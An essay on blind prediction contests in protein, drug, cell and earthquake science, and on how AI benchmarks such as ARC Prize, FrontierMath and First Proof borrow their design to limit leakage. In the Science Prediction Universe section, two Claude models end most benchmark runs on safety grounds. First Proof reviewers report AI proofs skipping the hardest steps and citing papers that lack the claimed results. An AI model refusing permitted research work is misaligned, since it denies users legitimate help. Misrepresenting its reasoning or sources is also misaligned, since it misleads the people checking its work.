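|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAPRI | How two or more proteins fit together | Ten models per group | Assessors | 11 complexes (eighth evaluation) |
| RNA-Puzzles | RNA structure | Three-dimensional models | Organisers, with software | 3 RNAs (second round) |
| Crystal structure tests | How a molecule packs | Lists of structures, then rankings of a shared set | CCDC | 7 targets (seventh test) |
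| CAGI | Measured or clinical effect of variants | One estimate per variant | Independent assessors | 28 to 19,138 variants |
| SAMPL | Binding strength or another property | One number per molecule | Organisers | Small sets of molecules |
| Virtual Cell Challenge, 2025 | Activity of about 18,000 genes | Simulated cells | Arc's software | 100 turned-down genes |

Much of the last column depends on the time and money needed to get an answer. A laboratory may need months or years to solve one complex or RNA, so CAPRI and RNA-Puzzles have to use the few structures that become available. A laboratory studying variants can make thousands of versions of one protein and measure them together. Arc could also measure many genes at once, but it had to pay for the experiment, whereas CASP receives structures that laboratories would have solved anyway. An organiser that pays for the experiment can control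 when the answers become public. CACHE, a drug-discovery challenge, goes further and commissions its measurements after the predictions are in.

Noise also depends on the subject. Two crystal structures of the same protein typically differ by a fraction of an ångström, while two halves of Arc's experiment agreed on only about 40 per cent of the changed genes. There is also no agreed measure of how close two cells are across 18,000 genes. Distances between atoms have a physical meaning, which makes it harder to earn a high GDT_TS with a nonsensical structure.

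Other differences are choices. The STK11 laboratory repeated its measurements, so CAGI's assessors knew the ceiling before they judged anyone, and Arc could have published the same figure for DES at the start. SAMPL limits each participant to one ranked entry, while Arc ran a live leaderboard that let teams try a trick and see whether it raised their score. Arc also let entrants supply the untreated cells against which its software judged their predictions. It set the floor at zero to avoid punishing a model that was weak on one measure and strong on the others. A floor somewhat below zero would have kept most of that leniency and still heavily penalized an error 37 times the baseline's.

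CASP's assessors can change the scoring after the predictions arrive, so in 2024 they could close a loophole they found in CASP's software. Arc's organisers also noticed problems with their competition, but they had promised 1,200 teams a fixed formula and prize money.

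## What if the answer can only be found after the prediction is made?

An organiser can avoid having to keep an answer secret by asking a question that nobody can answer yet, collecting the predictions, and only then running the experiment or waiting for events. But the results may take years, someone has to pay for the experiments, and the answer is often incomplete.

### Waiting for biologists to find out

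Since 2010, CAFA, the Critical Assessment of Functional Annotation, has tested predictions of what proteins do. Biologists describe these functions with standard terms from a catalogue called the Gene Ontology, which has separate sections for the chemistry a protein carries out, the larger process it contributes to, and its location in the cell. Curators read published experiments and record in databases which terms apply to which proteins. Each record is called an annotation.

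*ProLanGO*, a paper by entrants in the third round, describes the usual timetable. The organisers release the sequences of proteins whose functions are unknown or only partly known, and allow about four months for predictions. They then wait 6 to 12 months for new annotations to accumulate, and score entrants only on the proteins that received any.

The results of the fourth round took five years to appear. Ramola, De Paolis Kaluza and colleagues (2026), in *On the state of protein function prediction*, report that the round drew 148 methods from 70 research groups and that predictions had clearly improved since the second round. The paper appeared in June 2026, so entrants must have submitted by about the middle of 2021, when DeepMind was only just publishing its full AlphaFold2 paper. The results are therefore of little help in judging the methods a biologist would use now.

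A long wait does not guarantee a blind test either, because a new annotation can record an old experiment. Gillis and Pavlidis (2013), in *Characterizing the state of the art*, independently analysed the first round and found that many of the most informative predictions either recovered known sequence similarities or were "post-dictions" already documented in the literature. In the third round, the organisers noticed a large batch of new annotations for the fungus *Candida albicans* that had long been public in a specialist database and had just been imported into the main one. The organisers removed every *Candida* annotation whose assigned date fell before the prediction deadline, as Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2019) describe in *The CAFA challenge reports improved protein function prediction and new functional annotations*.

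### When a correct prediction counts as a mistake

If a program predicts a function that the database doesn't list, the program may be wrong, or nobody may have looked for that function. *Phylogenetic Profiling* states this principle, known as the open world assumption, as "absence of functional annotation is not evidence of absence of function".

CAFA's main score, F_max, combines precision (the share of predicted functions that are on record) with recall (the share of recorded functions that the program predicted), using the same harmonic mean as CASP's interface contact score. The organisers calculate it at every confidence threshold and keep the highest value. Suppose a protein really has five functions. A bold program names all five, and a cautious one names only the two best known:

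| Functions on record | Bold: precision | Bold: recall | Bold: score | Cautious: precision | Cautious: recall | Cautious: score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 of 5 | 0.40 | 1.00 | 0.57 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 4 of 5 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.67 |

The cautious program wins by a wide margin until biologists fill in the missing answers, and then it loses. This delay would most penalize a program that correctly predicted biology not yet in the databases.

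For the third round, the organisers had laboratories disable *Candida* genes one at a time and check whether the fungus could still form a biofilm, a layer of cells that sticks to a surface. The fungus needed 245 of the genes to do so, but the database listed only five of those. If the organisers had relied on the database, a program that named all 245 genes and no others would have had a precision of 2 per cent.

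The screen also missed 29 genes that the database linked to biofilms. One of them, Wor1, matters only when the fungus's mating pheromone is present, and the experiment was run without it. A negative result therefore shows only that no effect was seen under the conditions tested.

Judged against the fuller answers, no method reached an AUC above 0.60 on biofilm genes in *Candida* or in a bacterium (guessing gives 0.5). For the bacterium, a simple baseline that looked for genes active at the same times as known biofilm genes did better than every entrant. Zhou and colleagues suspect that broad activities like biofilm formation may be harder to predict than a protein's chemistry. A separate experiment on fruit flies went better. The researchers used CAFA predictions to help choose 29 genes not annotated for long-term memory, and about a dozen turned out to affect it.

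It is less clear how much missing annotations distort the rankings. Ramola and colleagues found that the order of the methods in the fourth round stayed stable over the five years in CAFA's traditional categories. It was less stable for proteins that already had annotations in one section of the catalogue and gained more in the same section. Incomplete records probably lower every method's score more than they change which method wins, except in that last category, where the methods also did worst.

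### Paying for the experiment

CACHE, the Critical Assessment of Computational Hit-finding Experiments, runs its own experiments to test predictions. It names a protein, and each team chooses up to 100 compounds that it expects to bind to the protein, mostly from the catalogue of a company that makes molecules to order. CACHE then buys the compounds and tests them all in the same way. By contrast, SAMPL and D3R asked for predictions of measurements that already existed.

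A challenge has two rounds. The first lets through any compound that might bind, to avoid rejecting real binders. In the second, each team with a hit picks up to 50 similar compounds. If the hit is real, some of these compounds should bind too, while a false signal is less likely to repeat. A committee of industry scientists who are not competing then scores the evidence.

Li, Ackloo and colleagues, in *CACHE Challenge #1*, and Herasymenko, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *CACHE Challenge #3*, give the results of two completed challenges:

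| | Challenge 1 | Challenge 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Protein | Part of LRRK2, linked to Parkinson's disease | Mac1, from the virus that causes COVID-19 |
| Published binders at the start | None | 161 |
| Teams that finished | 23 | 23 |
| Compounds tested in round 1 | 1,955 | 1,739 |
| Hits sent to round 2 | 73 (3.7%) | 28 (1.6%) |
| Teams with a hit in round 2 | 18 | 9 |
| Related compounds tested in round 2 | 714 | 296 |

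The two hit rates are not directly comparable. In the first challenge, a compound needed a signal in only one kind of binding test to count as a hit, and few of the 73 hits passed a second kind. The 28 hits in the third challenge had passed two kinds.

By the end of the first challenge, seven teams each had a family of related compounds that two different tests confirmed. These were the first compounds known to bind that part of LRRK2, though most drugs bind their targets hundreds or thousands of times more tightly.

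The lenient first round mattered because it kept a compound that a stricter rule would have thrown out. The compound, from David Koes's team at the University of Pittsburgh, showed signs of clumping together instead of dissolving, which can produce a false signal. A close relative that the team chose for the second round dissolved properly and bound about twice as tightly, and a second test confirmed the result. The team finished joint first in CACHE's published scores.

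Failures are harder to interpret than successes. One of the confirming tests worked only on compounds containing fluorine, so a real binder without fluorine had fewer chances to be confirmed. Li and colleagues therefore take the results as evidence that some methods work, but not that the others don't.

Each team also had few compounds, on average 85, with about three hits. With three hits in 85, the true hit rate could be anywhere from under 1 per cent to about 10 per cent. *Cache*, a paper by a team that had a single first-round hit, reports four more possible binders from the second round. Another kind of test partly confirmed one of them. These numbers are too small to justify calling that team's method worse than average. Estimating a hit rate of 3.7 per cent to within one percentage point would take nearly 1,400 compounds per team.

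To compare methods more directly, CACHE sent every team the full list of compounds that all the teams had chosen and asked which would bind. In the first challenge, no team did significantly better than chance. In the third, the team that did best on the shared list was not the one that had found the most hits of its own. Choosing from a list and searching a catalogue of billions may be different skills, or the numbers may be too small to support a conclusion.

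### Looking for something new

The third challenge asked for binders unlike those already published. More than 85 per cent of the compounds that teams chose looked new, but 27 of the 28 hits contained the same kind of ring structure as the known binders, a structure that imitates part of the protein's natural partner. The exception was a compound that all three chemists on the committee voted novel. For the second round, its team chose compounds that weren't closely related to it, and attempts to crystallise it with the protein failed, so it remains unconfirmed.

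Only the compounds that somebody chose were tested, so nobody knows how many others in the catalogue bind to Mac1. Herasymenko and colleagues could not tell whether there were few others or whether the programs had missed them.

Even among the chosen compounds, which ones appeared to bind depended on the test used. The researchers also soaked all 1,739 compounds into crystals of the protein and found 44 attached to it. Half of these had shown no clear binding in the earlier tests. Retesting identified three of the 44 as additional hits, but too late for the second round.

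### Designed proteins in living cells

Contests for designed proteins follow the same plan, except that entrants invent the molecule instead of choosing it from a catalogue. In the Bits to Binders competition, teams from 42 countries submitted 12,000 designs for a small protein that would attach to CD20, a molecule on the surface of certain immune cells and the cancers that arise from them. The organisers built the designs into CAR-T cells, which are immune cells engineered to attack whatever their added receptor recognises. A cell whose design recognises CD20 should multiply when it meets the target, so the organisers mixed the cells together and looked for designs that became more common.

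*Validation and analysis of 12,000 AI-driven CAR-T designs* reports that 707 designs, or about 6 per cent, passed, and that team hit rates ranged from 0.6 to 38.4 per cent. Differences that large are much easier to trust than those in CACHE, because pooling let the organisers test far more entries. They then tested the best designs individually, including whether the cells killed their targets. The paper also identifies features that would nearly have doubled the success rate if used to filter the entries, but the organisers found them after seeing the results, so a new contest is needed to confirm that the filter works.

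The AIntibody contest for computationally designed antibodies, announced in *AIntibody* (2024), also tests designs after entries close. According to *txbench ab*, a paper on a different benchmark, the contest was blinded and measured both how tightly the antibodies bound and their developability, meaning whether they have the properties a manufacturable drug needs. Developability matters because an antibody that binds its target tightly can still be useless as a medicine if it clumps or falls apart.

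These experiments come closer to measuring the real goal than a score for similarity to a known answer does, but they still don't measure it directly. Dozic and Lareau (2026), in *Crowdsourcing functional cell therapy binders from generative artificial intelligence*, note that nobody knows yet how well such small designed proteins will work as treatments. Finding out would take trials in patients, which are much slower and more expensive than a screen.

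### Forecasting earthquakes

Seismologists cannot commission an experiment to test a forecast, so they can only register it and wait. *Assessment of Point Process Models for Earthquake Forecasting* (2013) traces the practice to a working group formed in 2001, which invited competing forecasts instead of trying to agree on one. For its first experiment, scientists used data from before 2006 to forecast how many earthquakes California would have from 2006 to 2011, broken down by area, period and magnitude range. The project grew into the Collaboratory for the Study of Earthquake Predictability (CSEP), which runs such tests around the world.

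A forecast of 0.1 earthquakes in a bin is not wrong if one strikes there, or right if none does. CSEP therefore scores the whole forecast by its likelihood, which is the probability it gave to what actually happened. The standard version assumes that the count in each bin follows a Poisson distribution, the usual model for rare, independent events. If a forecast expects λᵢ earthquakes in bin i and nᵢ occur, its score is

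log-likelihood = Σ (nᵢ ln λᵢ − λᵢ − ln nᵢ!)

and higher is better. Take a region of 100 equal areas. Forecast A expects 0.1 earthquakes in each. Forecast B expects 0.8 in each of ten areas along a known fault and 0.022 in each of the other 90. Both expect ten earthquakes in total, so only the locations separate them. Each earthquake on the fault gives B an advantage of ln(0.8/0.1), or 2.08, and each one elsewhere costs it 1.50. If six strike on the fault and four elsewhere, B leads by 6.5, which means that the events were about 640 times more probable under B. If only three strike on the fault, A leads by 4.3.

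This rule punishes overconfidence so heavily that a forecaster who gives a bin zero chance scores minus infinity if an earthquake occurs there. The Virtual Cell Challenge of 2025, by contrast, replaced its worst scores with zero. The Poisson assumption is a weak point, because one earthquake often triggers others. *Enhancing the statistical evaluation of earthquake forecasts* (2024) adds statistical procedures for comparing forecasts and points out that in short-term forecasting the overwhelming majority of bins contain no earthquakes.

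The wait can last years. In August 2009 CSEP began an experiment in Italy with eighteen forecasts covering five or ten years, which the forecasters submitted to a testing centre at ETH Zurich. *Retrospective Evaluation of the Five-Year and Ten-Year CSEP-Italy Earthquake Forecasts* (2010) scored twelve of them against past earthquakes in the meantime, and discusses the trade-off between robust results and a short experiment. A shorter experiment gives an earlier answer, but one based on fewer earthquakes. The large earthquakes that people most want to forecast are also the rarest, so evidence about them accumulates slowest.

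### Proposals that no expert had made

In CASP, entrants try to match a structure that a laboratory has measured. The first CACHE challenge asked entrants to find molecules that bind to LRRK2, a task with many possible right answers, none of which were known when the challenge began. An organiser who checked entries against a hidden list of known binders would have marked a new and better one as a failure. Because CACHE tests the proposed molecule itself, no chemist needs to have thought of it or to agree with the reasoning behind it. In the third challenge, a player of an online puzzle game designed one of the better Mac1 binders, which went through the same tests as the compounds chosen by specialists.

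But a successful proposal doesn't show that the reasoning behind it was right. One team in the first challenge predicted that its compound would sit in the central cavity of the LRRK2 part. The crystal structure instead showed it where two copies of the protein meet. The researchers then blocked that site with a mutation, and the compound bound just as well, so the crystal structure probably showed the wrong site too. The compound does seem to bind, but nobody has established where.

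Some proposed molecules are never tested. Three of the seven most successful teams in the first CACHE challenge used programs that generated new molecules, and then had to look for the closest match that a supplier could provide. CACHE tested the match instead of the original molecule. About 7 per cent of the compounds that teams ordered from the main supplier could not be made.

The cost of testing also limits who can enter. CACHE had money for 25 teams in its first challenge, so it asked applicants to rate one another's methods without knowing whose they were, and invited the highest scorers. This is a fair way to allocate places, but it brings back the expert judgement that laboratory testing was supposed to replace. A method that other specialists found implausible could be turned away before anyone had tested its compounds.

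## Which parts of the design has AI evaluation already adopted?

For people who test general-purpose AI systems, as for CASP's founders, a developer's own score on public questions is weak evidence of how a system will do on new ones. AI evaluators have adopted CASP's design piecemeal. Its parts are unpublished answers, answers newer than the training data, predictions fixed before the answers come out, a test run by outsiders, judges who are not entrants, questions that developers have not seen in advance, and publication of every entry.

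### The common task method

Speech and language researchers were using much of this design several years before the first CASP. In the mid-1980s DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, began requiring the speech recognition groups it funded to work on the same task with the same training recordings. The National Bureau of Standards, renamed the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in 1988, kept back a set of test recordings, sent them out on a fixed date and scored the transcripts the groups returned. It used the word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number of words spoken. The groups then met to explain their methods. This became known as the common task method, and in 1992 NIST extended it to text search with a series of conferences called TREC, where human assessors decide which retrieved documents are relevant.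 The speech tests were easier to run than CASP in one respect, because any careful listener can write a correct transcript, so NIST could make its own answers and keep them secret for as long as it liked.

### SWE-bench Verified: public answers

SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real problems from open-source software projects. A model gets a description of a bug and the project's code, and passes if its changes satisfy a set of automatic tests. The original fixes are public, so the model's training data may include them.

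OpenAI gave up the benchmark on 23 February 2026. The Decoder, in *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*, and the research organisation Epoch AI both describe the company's audit, which found that leading models had been trained on some of the problems. The audit also examined 138 problems that models often failed. At least 82 of these (59.4 per cent), or 16 per cent of the whole benchmark, had tests that reject correct solutions.

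Flawed tests and memorisation make each other worse. If a test requires a function name that the bug description never mentions, a model that remembers the original fix will pass, but one that works out its own solution will fail. If all 82 flawed tests were like this and the other 418 were sound, a model with no memory of the fixes could score at most about 84 per cent, so a higher score would suggest memorisation.

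Researchers have kept using the benchmark. *Termination Lag* (2026), a November paper on when coding agents stop working, tested Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna and open models on it. According to its title, agents "solve early but stop late", but an agent that remembered a fix would also solve the problem early. The paper also used other benchmarks, which gives some protection against this confound.

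### Why hosted models are hard to test in secret

Test questions are hard to keep secret because most leading AI models run only on their developers' computers, so an evaluator has to send the questions to the company being tested. This matters less for CASP because a server's operator who receives a sequence still can't produce the measured structure without a laboratory, and CASP normally finishes with a target within weeks. AI evaluators tend to reuse their questions for years, which gives a company time to pay an expert to answer them. The questions could also accidentally end up in the company's training data through its logs.

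With web search, the model may also find the answer online, and its queries may send the secret question to someone else's server.

Evaluators can keep test questions secret from a model's developer if the developer has released the model for anyone to run. *Termination Lag* ran its three open models on Aurora, a supercomputer at Argonne National Laboratory, so any secret questions could have stayed under the researchers' control. With hosted models, evaluators have to rely on contracts or use each question only once.

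Cutting off internet access stops an AI agent from looking up answers, but it can still recall them from training. In October 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute published *ReproBAIT* (Muthupandiyan, Dur and colleagues, 2026), which tests whether coding agents can rebuild biological AI tools from limited descriptions without internet access. Software scores the rebuilt tools on held-out data. Two of the three tools are open source, so the models' training data probably included material about them. The researchers checked for memorisation and found moderate evidence consistent with it, which varied from agent to agent.

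### ARC Prize: contracts and verified scores

The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that François Chollet and Mike Knoop founded in 2024, sets abstract puzzles. In the first two versions, a solver sees a few examples of coloured grids changing according to a rule, then has to apply that rule to a new grid. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) describes the second version, ARC-AGI-2, as having 120 "semi-private" tasks, which are shown to commercial models during testing, and 120 private tasks, which are not.

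ARC Prize requires every company whose model it tests to agree not to keep any of the data, though it acknowledges that some tasks may leak anyway. It also turns off web search and releases a new version of the benchmark roughly once a year. It monitors the gap between scores on public and semi-private tasks, since a narrowing gap may mean that the semi-private tasks have leaked. But the gap would also narrow if a model could solve nearly every task, so this check is less reliable for very capable models.

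Since November 2025 the ARC Prize Foundation has published "verified" scores from its own tests on hidden tasks. It says developers' own figures can't be compared because they use different data and prompts (ARC Prize, 2025). AI companies are among its donors, but it says they get no access to the hidden tasks and no say over what it publishes. Three academics review the testing policy, but not each result. Scoring is automatic, and each score comes from a single run. On 120 tasks, a score near 50 per cent has a margin of error of about 9 percentage points from the choice of tasks alone.

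Evaluators who hide their tasks must still decide which version of a system to test and how much to spend running it. In late 2024 a preview of OpenAI's o3 scored 76 per cent on ARC-AGI-1's semi-private tasks at an estimated $200 per task, and 88 per cent at an estimated $20,000 per task. *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) reports that o3-medium, a version the public could use, scored 53 per cent. The preview's result was genuine, but it described a system that few people could run. ARC Prize now limits spending to $10,000 for a whole run.

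The software around a model also affects its score. In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent on ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive games, when it used ARC Prize's standard software for passing information to the model. It scored 99.9 per cent with software that let it use OpenAI's own methods of managing long conversations, according to the foundation's post *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. ARC Prize reports the two figures separately.

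The private tasks are safer, but the strongest models aren't tested on them. ARC Prize uses them in an annual Kaggle competition, which 1,455 teams entered in 2025. ARC Prize reports that the best entry solved 24 per cent of the private ARC-AGI-2 tasks, while the best verified commercial model at the time scored 37.6 per cent. All the winners published their code, which is close to what CASP asks of its entrants.

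### FrontierMath: secret questions with wrong answers

FrontierMath, run by Epoch AI, is a set of hard mathematics problems written by experts, nearly all of them unpublished. Most answers are a number or a formula, so a program can mark them. OpenAI paid for its development and, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, has exclusive access to part of it. *First Proof* (Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues, 2026), the paper behind another mathematics test, notes that this access covers solutions as well as questions. The equivalent in CASP would be an entrant that had funded the laboratories and held some of the structures. Its entry might still be fair, but readers would want to see its score on the other targets.

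The answers themselves were a bigger problem. In May 2026 Epoch AI announced that a review using AI had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. After human checking it released a corrected set on 12 June:

| | Tiers 1–3 | Tier 4 (hardest) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original problems | 300 | 50 | 350 |
| Corrected | 123 | 12 | 135 |
| Removed | 5 | 7 | 12 |
| Remaining | 295 | 43 | 338 |

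The FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 147 problems, 42 per cent of the original set. A system that solved every problem correctly might have lost marks on any of the faulty ones. backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, which reposts Epoch's announcements, reports that the correction raised scores but left the rankings broadly similar.

These errors probably persisted partly because FrontierMath's problems stayed private and few people could find the mistakes. Once a CASP round ends, by contrast, anyone can compare a reference structure with the predictions, and some laboratories have corrected their structures as a result.

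By September, GPT-6 Astra had solved 40 of the 41 private problems in Epoch's corrected Tier 4, a score of 97.6 per cent. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* reports that Epoch declared the tier saturated.

Epoch has since tried a test with no stored answers. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom) contains 68 questions associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős that were still open in August 2026. A model has to prove or disprove each one in Lean, a computer language in which software checks every step of a proof. Each model gets a budget of $300 per problem, and GPT-6 Astra solved two, or 3 per cent. No solutions existed to leak when the problems were chosen, but this protection is temporary. Epoch AI (2026) reported that 17 of the problems had since been solved. As of 29 October, every model it had evaluated had training data older than any of the solutions,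 but later models may not.

### First Proof: encrypted answers

First Proof imitates CASP's use of unfinished research more closely than the other tests do. Mathematicians often prove small results on the way to a larger one and keep them private until the whole paper is ready. Early in 2026, eleven mathematicians published ten questions based on such results and posted the proofs, each about five pages or less, online in encrypted form. They made the proofs readable on 13 February, about a week after publishing the questions. One of the eleven, Daniel Spielman of Yale, is quoted in Scientific American on why outsiders should do the testing. He said almost all papers about using language models come from the companies that make them, and "it comes across as a bit of an advertisement."

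Because the answers had never been online, the organisers could let models search the web. They had first tested about 20 candidate questions on models from Google and OpenAI, and dropped any for which a model found an existing answer that they hadn't known about. This screening showed the questions to two of the companies most likely to attempt them. Abouzaid and colleagues switched off the option that lets the companies train on conversations, but they note that Google still keeps the data for 3 days and OpenAI for 30, or longer in some circumstances.

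The first round had no formal grading and no rules about how people should use the models. Harvard, where one of the organisers works, reports that some of the solutions were nearly impossible to check, and that it was sometimes hard to tell how much a mathematician had steered the AI. Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* reports that the companies' internal efforts did far better than the models they sold, but outsiders could not inspect those efforts.

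For the second round, the organisers set up a foundation and ran the models themselves. They gave ten new problems to four AI systems between 28 May and 1 June, and specialists, whom Nature describes as anonymous experts in the relevant fields, graded the answers from 4 to 8 June. According to Harvard's Faculty of Arts and Sciences, the graders used a scale borrowed from journals: flawless, publishable with minor revisions, publishable with major revisions, or rejected. The best system got six or seven of the ten basically right. Harvard CMSA's *First Proof, Second Batch* (2026) announced that the organisers would also publish the referees' reports and the editors' reasoning.

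A correct proof can differ from the organisers' own, so somebody has to read it. CASP avoids this work by comparing coordinates. First Proof's questions are also slow to produce. Abouzaid and colleagues think a typical mathematician might come up with only a few suitable ones a year, and questions can't be reused in another round once they are published.

### Dream-Folding-Bench: CASP's targets, two years late

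*Dream-Folding-Bench* (Zheng, December 2026) tested 12 general-purpose coding agents (language models that write and run their own programs) from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic on targets from CASP16. The agents had a fixed time to predict the position of every atom and could not use specialised neural networks such as AlphaFold.

Dream-Folding-Bench is a retrospective benchmark because its targets were not blind. CASP ran the round they came from between May and August 2024, and Alexander and colleagues published descriptions of many of the structures in 2025. The benchmark's results are therefore not comparable with those of the groups that entered in 2024.

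The best agent, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, had an average GDT_TS of 56.9 when it could search databases of known sequences and structures, and 24.1 when it could not. AlphaFold3 had averaged 87.1 on single proteins when Elofsson entered it blind. With the databases, agents came close to AlphaFold3 on targets with a close template, but scored less than half as high when a search found no template. So their success came mostly from comparative modelling. The agents were also poor at judging their own work. When an agent made two attempts, standard energy calculations were barely better than guessing at picking the better one.

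The higher score depends on what the databases contained. They probably didn't include the targets' own structures, since an agent that could download the answers should have scored well above 57, and a search for templates found none for some targets. But structures of related proteins solved since 2024 could still have helped the agents, and no entrant had those at the time.

Taking the databases away doesn't remove what a model learned from similar data in training. Tu (2026, *Claude was trained on protein sequences at scale*) gave models the beginning of little-studied bacterial proteins and asked for the next amino acid. Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 could predict it, but not when Tu shuffled the sequence, and no other company's model could. The two models also succeeded on 56 proteins that first became public in August 2026 and had no close relatives among earlier published proteins,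 so they had learned something more general than a list of sequences.

The average of 24.1 is still fairly easy to believe, because leakage can only raise a score. An average that low means the agents usually got the fold wrong, whatever they remembered. Zheng's conclusion that people have "totally underestimated" coding agents at protein folding looks too strong for these numbers. The code appears under Google's name, so Google was apparently both running the test and competing in it, although a rival's model won.

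Researchers who train their own models can control leakage better. *Benchmarking Protein Structure Tokenizers as Generation Targets for Language Models* (2026) also used 155 domains from CASP16. Before training, the researchers removed structures newer than a cutoff date and sequences too similar to the targets. They also recorded each target's closest relative left in the training data, so they could report familiar and unfamiliar cases separately. But they started from an existing language model, and their filter could not remove data that model had already been trained on.

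### The parts compared

| Part of the design | ARC Prize, semi-private tasks | FrontierMath, Tiers 1–4 | First Proof, second round | SWE-bench Verified | Dream-Folding-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unpublished answers | Yes | Yes, except 12 problems | Yes | No | No |
| Answers newer than training data | Only while a version is new | Not for recent models | Yes | No | No |
| Predictions fixed before release | Answers stay secret | Answers stay secret | Yes | No | No |
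| Run by outsiders | Yes | Yes, with OpenAI's funding | Yes | Often run by developers | Apparently run by Google |
| Judges who are not entrants | Software | Software | Anonymous specialists | Software | Software |
| Questions unseen by developers | Until the first test | OpenAI has seen some | Until the test | No | No |
| All entries published | For public tasks | For public problems | Referees' reports promised | Depends on the tester | Code published |

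Publication is the part of the design that AI evaluators have adopted least, because they want to reuse their questions. CASP can publish everything because laboratories will supply new targets for the next round. First Proof also gives up reusing its questions, which leaves it with very few. If the best system in its second round got seven of ten right, its true success rate on problems of that kind could be from about 35 to 93 per cent.

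## Can the design measure general AI systems that outperform their judges?

First Proof's graders could follow the proofs they marked, even if they could not have found them. Evaluators will increasingly face work that no available expert can follow. CASP's assessors have always been in a similar position but can still rank the entrants.

The argument for copying CASP is that judges can evaluate a system on a task they cannot do themselves if five conditions hold. The correct answer must not depend on the system. Someone must find that answer by a method that people have separate reasons to trust, and whose errors are too small to hide the differences between systems. The answer must stay hidden until the system has submitted its own. A rule set in advance must determine how the two answers are compared and scored. Finally, there must be enough independent cases for luck to average out.

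Four kinds of work meet these conditions to different degrees:

| Condition | Unpublished experiments | Original mathematics | Months-long research | Contested advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer fixed independently | Yes | Many proofs may be right, but software can check a formal one | No | Only for factual parts |
| Trusted route to the answer | Repeated measurement | Proof-checking software, or expert readers | Only for single claims | Only for the option people choose |
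| Hidden until submission | Yes | Unnecessary for a formal proof | Only for single claims | Yes, if the outcome lies in the future |
| Scoring rule set in advance | Yes | Yes | Depends on judgement | No agreed rule |
| Enough independent cases | Few so far | Ten in each First Proof round | Very few | Few |

### Unpublished experimental results

Predicting experimental results is the closest match to CASP. *Science Prediction Universe* (Tu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gave AI agents a description of a laboratory experiment and up to eight hours to predict how candidates, such as battery electrolytes or antibody variants, would rank on a measured result. The agents could search the web and run simulations, but the measurements stayed on a separate grading system. One hundred public tasks came from recent papers, and 16 private ones came from unpublished experiments.

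The score is a rank correlation. If d is the gap between a candidate's submitted and measured places, and n is the number of candidates, then with no ties

ρ = 1 − 6 × Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

The best agent averaged 0.478 on the public tasks, on a scale where a perfect ranking scores 1 and random rankings average 0. In a single list of 16 candidates, that score would mean a typical error of about 4.7 places, compared with 6.5 for a random order.

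On the private tasks, twelve of the thirteen combinations of model, software and settings did significantly better than chance. The organisers needed working laboratories to find this out, but they did not have to forecast better than the agents.

The private test's weak point is its small number of independent cases. Eight of the 16 private tasks, with 155 of the 260 experiments, came from one project on nanobodies that bind the coronavirus spike protein. Three more tasks concerned variants of a single antibody drug. An agent that is good at antibody problems could therefore do well on most of the private test.

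The evidence shrank further because Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1 ended most of their runs on safety grounds. Only 28 tasks, one of them private, had scores for all thirteen entries.

### Original mathematics

In mathematics, the judge can be far weaker than the system, as long as the proof is formal. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He found it with the company's AI model Claude, and it consists of about 17 million lines of code in Lean, a proof-checking language. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that this is too much for any human to digest.

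The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof after four checks:

- The hypothesis was stated correctly. Experts had already vetted the version in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics.
- Dozens of people compiled the code and got the same output.
- Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem Alpöge had proved was the one in Mathlib.
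- Several proof checkers, written in different programming languages, accepted the proof. Two of them come with a formal proof that they cannot accept a false one.

Nobody needed a hidden answer, because the proof checkers test the logic itself. The remaining risk is that a valid proof proves the wrong statement. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) examined OpenAI's October release of claimed results on 372 open problems. Complete Lean proofs accompanied 42 per cent of them, but four days after the release nobody had confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. OpenAI had already withdrawn three proofs, and 14 others had needed repairs. Matching the statement was easier for the Riemann Hypothesis because Mathlib already contained a vetted version.

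The software also cannot explain a proof or judge its importance. Business Standard's *Riemann puzzle* reports that no conventional, readable explanation existed after the certification. The Clay Mathematics Institute requires at least two years of scrutiny and general acceptance by mathematicians before it awards its $1 million prize for the problem.

Proofs in ordinary language still need expert readers. In First Proof's third round, thirty reviewers graded anonymised solutions to ten unpublished problems. Wrong answers lost marks, so a system had a reason to submit nothing when it was unsure. First Proof (2026) reports that ProofCouncil, academic software that calls several commercial models, solved nine problems, while GPT-6 Astra alone solved seven. Solving nine out of ten is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 55 per cent to nearly 100, so the two-problem gap could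 easily be due to chance.

Reviewers of First Proof's second round found that AI solutions often treated routine steps meticulously but glossed over the hardest ones, and sometimes cited papers that did not contain the claimed result (Harvard CMSA). Reviewers who understood a problem less well than the system did would be the most likely to miss such gaps, so expert review becomes less reliable as unformalised proofs get harder. The organisers also say they have no concrete proposal for testing whether AI can produce interesting conjectures or useful definitions, which they consider at least as important as proving things.

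### Research projects that take months

A research project has no single right answer, because many good projects could start from the same question. *Can AI Evaluate AI Scientists?* (2026) describes marking by language models as a substitute for an answer key. Three models marked 75 AI-written papers on a scale from 1 to 5, and the marks from Claude and Gemini had a correlation of 0.907. The researchers took this agreement as evidence that the marking was reliable.

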